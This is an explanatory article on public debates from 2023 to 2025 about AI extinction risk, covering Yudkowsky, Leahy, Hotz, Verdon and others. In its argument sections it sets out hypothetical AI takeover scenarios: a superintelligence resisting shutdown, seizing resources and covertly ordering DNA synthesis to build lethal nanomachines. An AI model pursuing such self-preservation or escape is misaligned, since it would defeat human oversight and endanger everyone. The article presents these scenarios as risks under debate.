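# Livestreamed and podcast debates on AI extinction risk between doom proponents and technologist skeptics, 2023–2025

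## Who debated whom, and what were they arguing about?

On 15 August 2023, the programmer George Hotz and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky argued for 90 minutes about whether advanced AI will kill everyone. Hotz agreed with Yudkowsky that AI systems could improve themselves and that a very intelligent system could have almost any goal. But he did not accept that a program in a server farm could quickly surpass humanity and then wipe it out with microscopic machines, which he called an extraordinary claim that needed extraordinary evidence. Yudkowsky replied that people would die once AI was far enough ahead of them, however quickly or slowly it got there.

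Their exchange was one of a series of public debates about existential risk from AI, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's future. The debates took place between 2023 and 2025, mostly on podcasts and livestreams. AI doom proponents argued that advanced AI will probably kill or permanently disempower humanity. The technologist skeptics were programmers, physicists, computer scientists and founders who rejected that conclusion or the policies that the proponents draw from it.

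The dispute goes back to at least 2008, when Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson began debating how suddenly a self-improving AI would advance, as *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* recounts. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought the question to a mass audience, and the more capable GPT-4 followed on 14 March 2023. Later that month the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation, published an open letter asking laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that put extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. With restrictions on AI now under serious discussion, technologists who had ignored the argument had a reason to answer it.

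The skeptics responded on platforms they already used. Effective accelerationism (e/acc), a movement whose members want to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible, grew out of late-night audio rooms on Twitter, as one of its founders says in *grimes v. e/acc* (2023), the transcript of one such room. Two of its leaders, who used the pseudonyms "Beff Jezos" and "Bayeslord", had both argued about AI safety on a podcast, *Effective Accelerationism and the AI Safety Debate* (2023), by 11 March 2023. Early that year, Yudkowsky told the hosts of Bankless, a cryptocurrency podcast, that eminent scientists made fun of his view without engaging with the arguments for it, as *Full Transcript* records. In a live debate, an opponent at least has to stay and reply. Debates could also draw a large audience, and the one between Hotz and Yudkowsky received more than 200,000 views on YouTube.

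### The argument for doom

The Bankless interview contains a popular version of the whole case. Put in order, and with the technical names that proponents use for its parts, it runs like this:

1. AI will overtake people. A superintelligence is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. Yudkowsky set the bar higher still, at a system that outperforms the whole of human civilisation, and explained the idea through chess. When the program Stockfish picks a move, no human can find a better one. A superintelligence would have that advantage over humanity in every field.

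2. An AI that is better than people at everything is also better at building AI. Recursive self-improvement is the loop that follows, with each version helping to build a better one. Foom is the extreme case, a very fast jump from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. In the debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky put its timescale at "weeks or hours rather than years or decades".

3. Greater intelligence does not bring kinder goals with it. Orthogonality is the thesis that almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any goal. Yudkowsky asked the Bankless hosts to picture all possible minds as a giant sphere, with every human in one tiny corner. Minds as nice as humans, and nicer, exist somewhere in the sphere, but nobody knows how to reach in and pick one out.

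4. Nobody knows how to choose an AI's goals. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers or users intend. Training can make a system behave well under the conditions of training, but what it ends up wanting may be something else. Yudkowsky's example was human evolution. Natural selection optimised our ancestors for one thing, spreading their genes, and the result was a species that for most of its history had no idea what a gene was and that now uses condoms. He doubted that anyone could align a powerful AI even on the task of copying a strawberry, cell for cell, without destroying the world as a side effect.

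5. Very different goals favour the same means, such as gaining resources and avoiding shutdown. This thesis is instrumental convergence. An AI whose goals make no mention of people need not hate them in order to kill them, because their bodies and farms consist of atoms that it could use for something else. Connor Leahy, another doom proponent, put the point to Hotz more abstractly: across the range of things an agent might want, most ways of getting them involve increasing its own options.

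6. Humanity would lose the contest and get no second attempt. A clever AI would not announce itself. In Yudkowsky's scenario it emails orders to laboratories that synthesise DNA and pays some unsuspecting person to mix the products. From these it builds tiny self-replicating machines, and a few days later everyone dies at the same moment. A smarter mind, he added, might think of something better. He believed that researchers could solve alignment in 50 years if they had unlimited retries, as they do in ordinary science. Here the first serious failure would end the work.

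The argument depends on some of these steps more than others. Orthogonality establishes only that an indifferent superintelligence is possible. To show that one is likely, proponents need the claim that nobody can choose an AI's goals, and Yudkowsky's main evidence for it on Bankless was a single historical case, natural selection. He conceded that gradient descent, the method engineers use to train neural networks, works differently, but he expected it to produce stranger and possibly worse results. The argument does not need foom. By the time he debated Hotz, Yudkowsky still thought a fast jump was possible but no longer considered it a crux, meaning a point where changing one's mind would change the conclusion. The argument also gives no date, and when the Bankless hosts asked how close the critical threshold was, Yudkowsky answered, "How the heck would I know?"

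Liron Shapira, who hosts Doom Debates, uses a shorter version with three claims: "godlike" superintelligence is coming soon, we will not align the first ones, and even with aligned ones the equilibrium is lethal (Shapira 2026, *Will AI Actually Destroy Humanity*). The last claim goes beyond the Bankless case and is aimed at people who think we would be safe if many humans each had an obedient superintelligence.

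Debaters often state their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing such a catastrophe. In *Why I Started Doom Debates*, Shapira (2026) gives his as about 50 percent over roughly twenty years, and adds that anything from 10 to 90 percent would be reasonable. A video maker at the same talk gave 80 percent if humanity builds superintelligence, and a lower figure overall because people might stop it from being built. These figures are hard to compare because two debaters can agree on how dangerous the technology is and still give different numbers if they disagree about whether anyone will build it.

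### The participants

Yudkowsky is a decision theorist who founded the community blog LessWrong and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies alignment. By 2023 he expected humanity to lose. Asked on Bankless what he would do with absolute power over AI research for the rest of the decade, he said he would shut down the large clusters of AI chips.

Leahy had built the technology he warned about as a co-founder of EleutherAI, a volunteer group that released open-source language models. He then ran Conjecture, a company working on AI that people can control. Greenberg (2023) interviewed him about Conjecture's safety proposal and other topics in *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* Leahy was less fatalistic than Yudkowsky. He told Hotz that enough smart people could solve alignment in about ten years, but that the work was not on track. He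 wanted limits on computing power in the meantime.

Shapira, an entrepreneur, describes his earlier self as "mostly just a guy on Twitter". In 2023 he debated a group of accelerationists and then Hotz. Some listeners told him he had done better against Hotz than Yudkowsky had. He started Doom Debates in mid-2024.

On the skeptics' side, Hotz made his name by breaking the software locks on the iPhone and the PlayStation 3, and Sony sued him over the PlayStation. He later founded a company that makes self-driving software and then Tiny Corp, which works on AI computing. He was not a simple optimist, and when Fridman asked him in *Transcript for George Hotz* how the human species might end, he said the most obvious way he could see was people amusing themselves to death.

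Guillaume Verdon is the physicist behind the Beff Jezos account. In *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Lonsdale describes him as the former quantum deep learning lead at Google X, the company's lab for experimental projects, and says he started e/acc as a counterforce to "degrowth and doomer movements". Verdon also co-founded Extropic, a start-up that designs a new kind of computing hardware. He debated Shapira under his pseudonym. Forbes then revealed his identity, as Reason's *Guillaume Verdon* (2024) notes, before he debated Leahy.

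Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and computer scientist, created the mathematical software Mathematica. His best-known idea, computational irreducibility, is that for some processes, nobody can find the outcome faster than by running them step by step. He had no political programme comparable to Verdon's, and his conversation with Yudkowsky was closer to a philosophical inquiry than to a contest.

Two podcast hosts held most of the debates. Dwarkesh Patel runs the Dwarkesh Podcast, an interview show that TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* called "vital listening" for people who work on AI. Tim Scarfe runs Machine Learning Street Talk, a technical show on AI, cognitive science and the philosophy of mind. Both men intervened little. Patel promised to "mostly stay out of the way" at the start of *What Are the Risks of AI Superintelligence According to Hotz and Yudkowsky?* (2023). In *On the Debate Between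 Jezos and Leahy*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote that the moderator was nearly absent from Verdon's debate with Leahy too, and thought this made it fairer.

### The main debates

Most of these were long-form debates: recorded exchanges of about 90 minutes or more with few or no timed turns.

| Date | Participants | Venue | Length | Question most disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2023 | Hotz, Leahy | Machine Learning Street Talk | About 90 min | Should powerful AI be in everyone's hands or under restriction? |
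| 15 August 2023 | Hotz, Yudkowsky | Dwarkesh Podcast, live on Twitter and YouTube | 90 min | How fast will AI advance, and would superintelligences cooperate against humans? |
| September 2023 | Shapira; Verdon, Bayeslord and other accelerationists | Audio room on X (formerly Twitter) | 3 h 53 min | Can AI improve itself fast enough to escape control? |
| October 2023 | Shapira, Quintin Pope | Audio room on X | 1 h 20 min | Have existing training methods already solved alignment? |
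| 3 February 2024 (release) | Verdon, Leahy | Machine Learning Street Talk | 3 h | Should society restrict any technology in advance? |
| 11 November 2024 (release) | Wolfram, Yudkowsky | Machine Learning Street Talk | 4 h 19 min | Would an AI have goals of its own, and can anyone predict them? |
| From mid-2024 | Shapira and guests | Doom Debates | Varies | Why is the guest's P(doom) below 50 percent? |

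At first, only people who were in the room or found the audio afterwards heard the September 2023 debate. Shapira released it as a podcast more than two years later, under the title *I Debated Beff Jezos and His "e/acc" Army* (2025). Long recordings also let debaters wander from the announced subject. The chapter list for Machine Learning Street Talk's *Showdown Between e/acc Leader And Doomer* (2024) shows Verdon and Leahy discussing whether to ban any technology at all within about five minutes, and the first chapter on AI comes only after an hour. Interest in such debates continued after 2025. Shapira reported in *Who Paid $10,000 to Debate Yudkowsky?* (2026) that an anonymous challenger put $10,000 in escrow in spring 2026 for a debate with Yudkowsky.

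### Where the skeptics part ways

The skeptics held different positions, some of them hard to reconcile. One objection was about timing. Hotz told Yudkowsky that superintelligence would not arrive within ten years. The next day, in *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023), he predicted that the rise of thinking machines would be as "slow and predictable" as that of the "muscle machines" before them.

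Wolfram and Pope raised different objections about AI systems' goals. According to Machine Learning Street Talk's *Eliezer Yudkowsky and Stephen Wolfram on AI X-risk* (2024), Wolfram acknowledged risks but questioned whether AI systems would necessarily develop the goal-directed behaviour that Yudkowsky feared. Pope, a machine-learning researcher, thought engineers could already shape what a system does. In the Doom Debates episode notes, Shapira summarises Pope's view as being that alignment was "basically already solved".

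Some debaters accept much of the danger but fear the remedy more. Hotz also belongs in this group. Two weeks before he met Yudkowsky, he agreed with Leahy that intelligence is very dangerous, but he feared a small group having a superintelligence when he had none. Verdon shared the worry about central control and also complained that delay does harm. In *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a speaker argues that the trouble of the past fifty years has been stagnation, that slow growth turns politics into a zero-sum fight, and that society should push technology forward as hard as possible. Verdon answered "Nailed it" when asked whether this was e/acc.

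Different evidence is relevant to each of these objections. Trends in chips and algorithms can support or weaken Hotz's timetable, and experiments on trained models can test Pope's optimism, but neither would show whether a government that controlled all large computers would abuse that control. If a doom proponent proved to Hotz that superintelligence was five years away, he might only become more anxious to have one of his own.

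Even people who agree about the danger disagree about much else. In the summer of 2023 the podcaster Coleman Hughes brought together Yudkowsky, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, all of whom accepted that AI could go catastrophically wrong. In *Will AI Destroy Us?*, Aaronson (2023) guessed that Hughes had wanted the three most divergent worldviews that still shared that premise, and recalled that he and Marcus sometimes sided against Yudkowsky.

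## Why did Yudkowsky's 2023 podcast appearances divide even those who agreed with him?

Between February and April 2023, Yudkowsky gave three long podcast interviews and published an article in TIME calling for a worldwide halt to the training of powerful AI. Among people who shared his fear of AI, some thought an interview explained his views better than anything he had written, while others wanted him to stop giving interviews.

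### Three interviews

Ryan Sean Adams and David Hoffman hosted Bankless, a podcast for cryptocurrency investors. They had planned to end the February episode by discussing how crypto and AI might interact, but when they reached that topic, Adams said it all felt pointless. In an introduction he recorded afterwards, he advised anyone not ready for an existential crisis to skip the episode. He said he had valued Yudkowsky's honesty the way a patient values a doctor's honesty about a terminal illness.

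Yudkowsky also explained why he had so little hope left, tracing it to 2015. Elon Musk had attended a conference on AI risk, and Yudkowsky thought powerful people might at last be taking notice. But the conference led to OpenAI, which he considered close to the worst possible response. By 2023 he was on sabbatical, burned out after twenty years of work. When Adams asked what a younger person with more stamina should do, he replied, "I don't have really good answers."

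Many of Yudkowsky's replies were short and final. When Adams asked why people could not build good AIs to fight the bad ones, Yudkowsky said that nobody knows how to build a good one, and that the first very powerful AI will kill everybody before anyone finds out. Adams repeated the answer and moved on. He had admitted in the introduction that he did not know enough to disagree, so the audience heard Yudkowsky state his view at length with hardly any challenge.

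Lex Fridman had a much larger and more general audience. CJR's *The Idiot* (2025) describes him as one of the world's most popular interviewers and calls his style "anti-journalistic". His 3-hour-23-minute conversation with Yudkowsky, episode 368, came out at the end of March. To convey what a large gap in intelligence would feel like from the inside, Yudkowsky asked Fridman to imagine being a very fast mind shut in a box, in a world of slow and much stupider aliens, and to say what he would do. Fridman kept drifting to other subjects and Yudkowsky kept leading him back. Listeners on Yudkowsky's side found this painful to hear, and one suggested he should have given Fridman a few options to choose from.

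In a friendlier exchange, Yudkowsky and Fridman discussed whether anyone would recognise general intelligence when it arrived. Yudkowsky said it would be like boiling a frog gradually, with no clear line to cross. Fridman wondered whether somebody might kiss the frog and turn it into a prince, meaning that the change might be sudden and unmistakable. Yudkowsky, who was known for predicting sudden jumps, conceded in passing that he had expected more of that himself, and that GPT-4, which seemed to be right on the threshold, was "not quite how I expected it to play out."

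Patel recorded his roughly four-hour interview the day after the TIME article appeared and released it in April. Unlike the other hosts, he came with objections and kept pressing them. One was that language models learn from human writing and so should start out with something like human psychology. When Yudkowsky asked why he assumed that, Patel said that the training text is human and that a model has to simulate the thoughts and feelings behind it in order to reproduce it. Yudkowsky then asked, in effect, whether an actor who plays Buffy the Vampire Slayer turns into Buffy.

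Behind the sarcasm, Yudkowsky was arguing that a model that learns to predict everyone on the internet has to switch from one person to another as soon as the speaker changes, which no human has ever had to do. He concluded that whatever does the predicting is not a human. Patel then made a weaker claim, that a mind trained on human text is at least more likely to turn out well than one with no human influence. Yudkowsky agreed that it might be ten times more likely, but said that this meant "0% instead of 0%."

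### Complaints about how he argued

The harshest criticism came from his own side. Under *Catching the Eye of Sauron*, a LessWrong post criticizing the movement's handling of public opinion, one commenter who said they loved Yudkowsky wrote that his approach on the podcasts was "doing much more harm than good." The commenter said everyone they had heard from outside the community had come away irritated or with a bad impression. They wanted Yudkowsky to improve quickly or step aside, and thought he was unlikely to find the energy to improve in his current despair. Another reader proposed replacing him with Connor Leahy, whom they described as smart, funny and charming, and wanted Leahy to appear on Fridman's show.

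Yudkowsky might have accepted part of this. Near the end of his Bankless appearance, he said he mostly expected the interview to do more harm than good, though for a different reason. He thought listeners would rush to him with clever solutions that did not work.

Yudkowsky's despair was unpleasant to hear, and it also left listeners with nothing to do. On Bankless, he said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem, and his advice came down to not making things worse. A few weeks later, at the end of March, he called in TIME for an enormous political intervention, including a treaty between governments. When Patel asked what the article was for, since governments were unlikely to agree to the treaty, Yudkowsky said he had assumed the idea had no popular support but now thought he might have been wrong. Friends had told him that people outside the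 technology industry, on first hearing about the danger, often said that maybe nobody should build such a thing.

Some also complained that Yudkowsky assumed too much background knowledge. A listener to the Fridman episode thought he had never properly explained instrumental convergence. Without that explanation, the listener argued, newcomers assume that an AI would have to take some extra step, such as turning hostile, before it came into conflict with people. Yudkowsky often used analogies where newcomers needed definitions. On Bankless he compared AI to a rocket, an insecure operating system, and nuclear weapons made out of laundry detergent that produce gold until the pile is big enough to ignite the atmosphere. Such analogies are hard for newcomers to follow because they have to work out each time which features apply to AI. One critic advised him to prepare a five-minute version of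 his argument without jargon and practise it on people who had never heard of him.

The same critic thought the Patel interview was much better. Yudkowsky's habit of answering a question with another question may help to explain why. It works when the other person holds a definite position and is willing to defend it, as Patel was. Each "why do you assume that?" then brings out another step of the reasoning, and the audience can see where it fails. Fridman preferred not to commit himself, and listeners noticed that he grew uncomfortable whenever Yudkowsky turned a question around on him. That left Yudkowsky with no definite position to question, and he sounded impatient. One listener, who recognised the habit in himself, remarked that when he got frustrated with people for not understanding, he was probably boring them.

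Patel raised the complaint about certainty with Yudkowsky directly, telling him that saying we should be wary is different from saying there is no hope. He suggested that an AI might keep people around because it needs fresh human writing to predict. Yudkowsky replied that anyone can invent such stories, and that once a story has more than about five words, the added details push its probability down to basically zero. That is a fair point about any particular happy ending, but it applies equally to Yudkowsky's story of an AI that orders proteins by mail and builds microscopic bacteria. His answer is that the bacteria are only one of many routes to an outcome he expects anyway. Patel doubted that expectation. If nobody understands what happens inside these systems, as both men agreed, it is hard to see how Yudkowsky could be so sure of the result.

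Commenters under *Catching the Eye of Sauron* also argued at length about the fedora Yudkowsky wore for some of his appearances. Some pointed out that many people online associate fedoras with resentful young men, and said that saving the world mattered more than his choice of hat. Others thought that telling people to dress differently would make the movement look fake. One of them guessed that Yudkowsky was reclaiming the fedora on purpose, but later reported that, according to Yudkowsky's own Twitter posts, he just liked how it looked and was open to suggestions for other hats.

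### Complaints that he never gave his reasons

Some listeners came away worried but unconvinced and went looking for the full argument in writing, so better speaking and a different hat would not have satisfied everyone. A commenter under *Catching the Eye of Sauron* wanted a document that a person could read in a few hours, with every term explained and every claim referenced, and that Yudkowsky would accept as the version to attack. The commenter wrote that many people were asking for this and nobody seemed to have an answer. A listener to the Patel interview wished that Yudkowsky had spent the time writing such a paper.

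Other readers offered substitutes. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, suggested a paper he had written with two colleagues, which he thought was the closest thing to Yudkowsky's arguments in a form that could pass peer review. Someone who liked the paper replied that it had the same gap as every other explanation. Ngo and his colleagues carefully explained how an AI might acquire dangerous goals, but spent only a few words on how it would then get into weapons factories by hacking or persuasion.

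The discussion that followed shows why this gap is hard to close. One commenter said that nobody can describe in detail what something smarter will do, because it will think of better steps. He still suggested that an AI could make a fortune on the stock market, buy weapons manufacturers and have them install its software. Another commenter replied that major stock markets check investors' identities, and that dozens of competent people would cross-check anyone moving that much money. The first commenter's principle is sound, and it is the reason nobody can predict a chess engine's winning move. But a person who accepts it here has to take on trust the step they doubted. When a doom proponent offers a concrete story instead, critics often find holes in it.

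Yudkowsky gave several reasons for his view on Bankless, including the example of natural selection, and they were specific enough for Quintin Pope to write a long rebuttal, *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*. But listeners didn't get a version of the argument complete enough to check. Some of his defenders admitted that the whole movement lacked one. One of them said that people had been trying to write it for years, and that Yudkowsky's own attempt was too technical for the purpose.

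### The defence

Many people liked the interviews. A listener who recommended the Patel episode to fellow effective altruists called it the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking so far, and said he had learned the views more efficiently from it than from the essays. He also thought Yudkowsky could use some help with public relations. A commenter under *Catching the Eye of Sauron* defended the interviews by pointing to their reach. A friend who had never read LessWrong was now blogging about why everyone was going to die, and the commenter's wife, who wasn't particularly interested in AI, was getting TikTok videos with the same message.

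Yudkowsky's TIME article had similar effects. One reader reported that a very non-technical friend had sent them a link to it because she knew they worried about that sort of thing. The article also persuaded John Sherman, who started a podcast called For Humanity to warn the public, according to *Effective Altruists and Rationalists Views*.

Yudkowsky defended his approach as honest. "When everything is in ruins, you might as well speak the truth," he told the Bankless hosts. A person who believes his family will die but says so in a measured, professional tone is hiding something from his audience, and listeners may reasonably infer from his calm that the danger is not so serious. One listener, who disagreed with him about a lot, argued that he must be sincere, since nobody will be left to give him credit if he is right. Another answered that his extreme view had already brought him a good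 deal of influence, more than a mainstream one would have.

Both sides argued mostly from anecdotes. One of the few figures came from a poll, on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris, on whether people should take Yudkowsky seriously. Of 571 respondents, 300 said no. Respondents were self-selected, and nobody asked them whether an interview had changed their minds, so the poll shows only that an audience used to long podcasts was split roughly in half. Yudkowsky later described a more direct influence. Some people working on a national ban on new datacentres asked his opinion of it, and he told them that an AI in another country could kill Americans just as easily. They then added limits on exporting AI chips, and he believed that his words had plausibly made the difference.

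The anecdotes are compatible, because an alarming speaker can win a few people over completely and put many others off. Yudkowsky's harshest critic predicted this, and feared that if half the experts were persuaded while the other half hardened their opposition out of irritation, AI policy would end up gridlocked like climate policy. Another commenter was happy with persuading half the population. A third thought half would be the worst result, enough to make campaigners feel important but too little to get anything done.

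The sympathisers therefore disagreed largely about whom they needed to persuade. A movement that needs gifted researchers and committed activists can succeed while annoying most of its audience, but one that needs the United States and China to sign a treaty can't. Yudkowsky began asking for a treaty in March 2023, but his manner suited recruitment much better than diplomacy.

### The sentence about airstrikes

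Yudkowsky's TIME article of 29 March, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut It All Down*, called for an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armies. States would track every AI chip sold and lower the legal limit on computing power as training methods improved. He wrote that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a cluster of chips, the others should fear a war less than a breach of the moratorium, and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike." He also wrote that countries with nuclear weapons should accept "some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

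Within days, people were interpreting this very differently. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to nuke countries that refused to stop. The headline was defensible, because he had ranked preventing extinction by AI above preventing a full nuclear war, but the report was wrong about the threat. In a note he added on 31 March, he explained that the nuclear risk he had in mind was retaliation by a country whose datacentre the allies had bombed with conventional weapons. He saw no reason to drop the taboo on using nuclear weapons first.

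The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and others said the article called for violence. Yudkowsky answered on 30 March that every law ultimately rests on force, and that George Orwell and Robert Heinlein had taught him to be open about it. He argued that people who defy a law go to jail, and the police may shoot them if they try to escape, but nobody says that proposing a law incites violence.

That reply works well for countries that have signed a treaty, but less well for the case Yudkowsky had written about, a country outside the agreement. He granted that an alliance which declares in advance that it will strike non-signatories is "extraordinary", and offered Israel's 1981 bombing of an unfinished Iraqi reactor as a precedent. A commenter on a forum copy of the TIME article thought Israel had been right to bomb the reactor but rejected the comparison, because the strike was unlawful and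 no treaty had authorised it. Even when experts feared that nuclear weapons would spread everywhere, the commenter argued, states never signed an agreement to bomb anyone who seemed to have a reactor. The commenter thought the proposal's lack of precedent was what mattered, and that whether to call it violent was a quibble.

The argument resumed in the spring of 2026, after a 20-year-old man allegedly threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman and then threatened to kill everyone at the company's headquarters. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* described the attack as part of escalating political violence over AI. The suspect had apparently joined an online chat group run by campaigners for a pause in AI development, and some people blamed the doom proponents. Liron Shapira asked on social media for someone to argue that people like him had called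 for violence, and John Alioto, an AI engineer who had worked for Microsoft and Google, accepted.

In *Did Eliezer Yudkowsky Really Call for VIOLENCE?*, Shapira and Alioto spent about an hour trying to find out what they disagreed about. Shapira described Yudkowsky's proposal as a tree of possibilities. On most branches, the great powers sign, nobody dares to build a forbidden datacentre, and nobody gets hurt. One branch ends in an airstrike, and he thought it misleading to define the whole proposal by that outcome. Alioto answered that Yudkowsky had provided no exception for civilians or for allies who never signed. He asked whether the coalition would bomb Paris if France stayed out and built a datacentre there. Shapira conceded some of this, agreeing that a pact between only the United States and China that bombed everyone else would be lawless by international standards.

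Shapira then asked what Alioto would have thought if Yudkowsky had asked governments to be willing to use "sufficient enforcement" and had not mentioned an airstrike. Alioto said he would have agreed with Yudkowsky, and would have understood the phrase to include military intervention. He considered the version with the word "airstrike" a call for violence "because it contains violence."

Alioto objected both to the wording and to the treatment of countries that never signed, and the second objection is much stronger. If "sufficient enforcement" may mean bombing, the softer wording leaves the policy unchanged and only makes it harder to see. Yudkowsky also had a reason to be explicit. He wrote in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026) that wars often start because one country fails to foresee what will make another fight. He cited one historical view that Hitler took Britain's polite warnings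 over Poland for weakness. A government that might one day bomb a datacentre should therefore say so early and plainly. The text does support Alioto's objection about countries that never signed. Shapira's usual defence, that every strictly enforced treaty works this way, goes further than Yudkowsky's own claim.

The debate brought Alioto and Shapira closer. Alioto said several times that neither Yudkowsky nor Shapira was responsible for the attack on Altman's house. Shapira said he had once thought that people who heard a call for violence in the article were being disingenuous, but he now believed they really heard a huge difference between "airstrike" and "enforcement".

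Near the end, Shapira raised a harsher argument circulating online that anyone who truly expects AI to kill everyone should condone attacks like the one on Altman. Alioto rejected it once he understood it. In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, Yudkowsky answers that such attacks cannot achieve anything. If somebody ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy its unused chips, and if one researcher died, somebody else would make a different advance a few months later. Stopping 5 percent of AI research would not save 5 percent of the people. Only a worldwide ban could help, and only states can impose one. This argument is more reassuring than a simple condemnation because it does not depend on anyone's moral restraint. Yudkowsky also complained that opponents had invented quotations in which he called for "bombing" or "nuking" datacentres, and mentioned that TIME had given him one day to write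 his piece for the magazine.

### The book, and what changed

By 2024 Yudkowsky's side had a specific request. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, 2024) announced that it aimed to convince the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. It wanted policymakers to understand the danger fully, because it expected ordinary political bargaining to weaken any law until it was useless. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, published the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which gave critics a written version of the case to quote and attack.

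The dispute over style continued with the book. Alioto objected to the title as well as to the airstrikes, and said that "Everybody dies" was the least subtle thing anyone could write. But MIRI (2025) quoted a reader who called the parables "very well told", and reported that The New Yorker had put the book on its list of the year's best so far. An institute naturally repeats praise and leaves out criticism, so this is weak evidence of how most reviewers received the book. Still, it makes sense that parables would work better in print, where an author can revise a comparison until it is clear and a confused reader can reread it.

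Yudkowsky's writing had also become easier for outsiders to follow. In 2026, he asked readers to picture armies of flying drones instead of the self-copying machines from the Bankless interview. He explained that more dangerous technologies were within an AI's reach but would take longer to describe. He also sounded less hopeless, and wrote that some politicians had turned out far more sensible than he had expected.

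Complaints about Yudkowsky's manner in live conversation continued. One listener who heard him on Ezra Klein's podcast thought he was unprepared, defensive and at times incredulous. In 2026 he debated the anonymous challenger who had put up $10,000. The challenger interrupted, shouted and swore, and Yudkowsky wore a steampunk costume. In *Please Be Serious*, a writer who also believes that AI threatens humanity's existence argued that Yudkowsky should have refused, because a well-known person's reputation is worth protecting and he was damaging his by taking part in a farce. The writer thanked him for founding so much of the field and hoped he would go on writing, but begged him to stop appearing in public.

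Sympathisers split again. One commenter on *Please Be Serious* dismissed the debate as an unimportant oddity and thought Yudkowsky's media appearances in general were "doing great work." Another, who was not fond of Yudkowsky, considered the silly outfit and loud drum-banging close to his best available strategy. This commenter wrote that he had always been good at attracting unusual people, and that those people had been unusually good at spreading his ideas.

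## Should powerful AI be spread widely or restricted? Leahy against Hotz and Verdon

If every country obeyed the treaty that Yudkowsky wanted, nobody would have a superintelligence. George Hotz and Guillaume Verdon thought that restrictions would instead let governments and a few large companies keep the technology and deny it to everyone else. Connor Leahy argued against Hotz in August 2023 and against Verdon in a debate released six months later. According to Clearer Thinking, Leahy had worked on open-source AI at EleutherAI before he moved to closed-source work at Conjecture.

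### Chicken man

Tim Scarfe of Machine Learning Street Talk asked Hotz and Leahy each for a ten-minute opening statement. Hotz began by agreeing with Leahy that humanity was in terrible trouble. He said people had changed little between 1980 and 2020, while computers had gone from the Apple II to powerful laptops. He argued that computers were bound to overtake people, and he saw no reason for them to stop improving when they did. Politics might speed this up or slow it down a little, but only a catastrophe such as a nuclear war would reverse it. He thought people could still decide who got the new power.

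Hotz explained his fear with a story about a farm where one "chicken man" rules many chickens. In his telling, the man rules because he is more intelligent, not because he is bigger, since cow man rules cows much larger than he is. Hotz said that if the authorities restrict open-source AI and let only trusted people have the computing power, then the trusted people are chicken man and he is a chicken.

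His argument has four premises:

1. AI will surpass people whatever anyone decides.
2. A large enough advantage in intelligence gives its owner control over everyone else.
3. Owners with that much control will exploit the rest.
4. Restrictions would hand the advantage to a few governments and companies.

Hotz concluded that AI should be in as many hands as possible.

Leahy agreed with much of this. He said that a controllable superintelligence in the hands of a sadist would in a sense be worse than one that simply wiped everyone out. But he did not think anyone would manage to control one. Unless people first solve some very hard technical problems, he argued, superintelligences will not work for their owners but will fight or cooperate with one another and ignore humans. On this view, the AI itself is chicken man, and a farmer keeps chickens only for their meat. Once he finds a better source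 of meat, the chickens can expect the fate of horses after people stopped using them for transport.

Leahy's objection works against Hotz's second premise, that owning a superintelligence means controlling it. If nobody can control one, distributing copies creates many nonhuman chicken men. But Hotz's fear applies again if somebody does solve alignment, because that person could then rule everyone else. The two men were describing different dangers, and a measure against one can make the other worse. In a later Cognitive Revolution interview, *Pick Your Poison*, Zvi Mowshowitz was still weighing a world with one dominant AI against a world with many.

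Hotz's fourth premise is also open to doubt, because a limit that applied to governments and companies alike would not create a chicken man. Vitalik Buterin, who founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, ran nine Twitter polls asking people to choose between giving one group a ten-year head start on advanced AI and delaying it by ten years for everyone. In all nine, quoted in the essay *E/acc and the political compass of AI war*, a majority chose delay, usually by at least two to one. The polls were small, but the people who answered them apparently shared Hotz's fear of monopoly and drew the opposite conclusion. Buterin also thought people didn't trust any particular institution with the power to run such a scheme, which is much closer to Hotz's view.

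### Can people cooperate without a tyrant?

Leahy said he was, unusually for him, the more optimistic of the two about people. Adult male chimpanzees from rival bands are likely to attack each other when they meet, whereas strangers in a modern city mostly don't. He had seen a video of a furious politician screaming in a colleague's face in parliament, and nobody threw a punch. Leahy called coordination a technology that people can improve, like any other, by designing institutions that give everyone a reason to cooperate.

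Hotz had moved to Berkeley in 2014 and visited Yudkowsky's institute, joking that he was there to join the cult. He came away thinking that its members understood practical politics poorly. He told Leahy that he would at least have a chance against another chimpanzee, but has none against the FBI. In his view, people keep the peace because an overwhelming power has frightened and propagandised them into it. He wanted a world where individuals could produce their own food, water and electricity, and where it would take a crowd to overpower one person.

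Leahy asked whether the median American or the median Somali is less afraid, and Hotz said the American. Leahy then asked why Hotz didn't live in Somalia, where there was so much less government. Hotz compared himself to a tiger too weak to give up the free food in a comfortable zoo. He added that America gave him a better chance of using AI to build a spaceship and escape. Leahy asked whether it would be acceptable for some tigers to get tired of the wild and build a zoo together. Hotz said it would, but that zoos don't come about that way.

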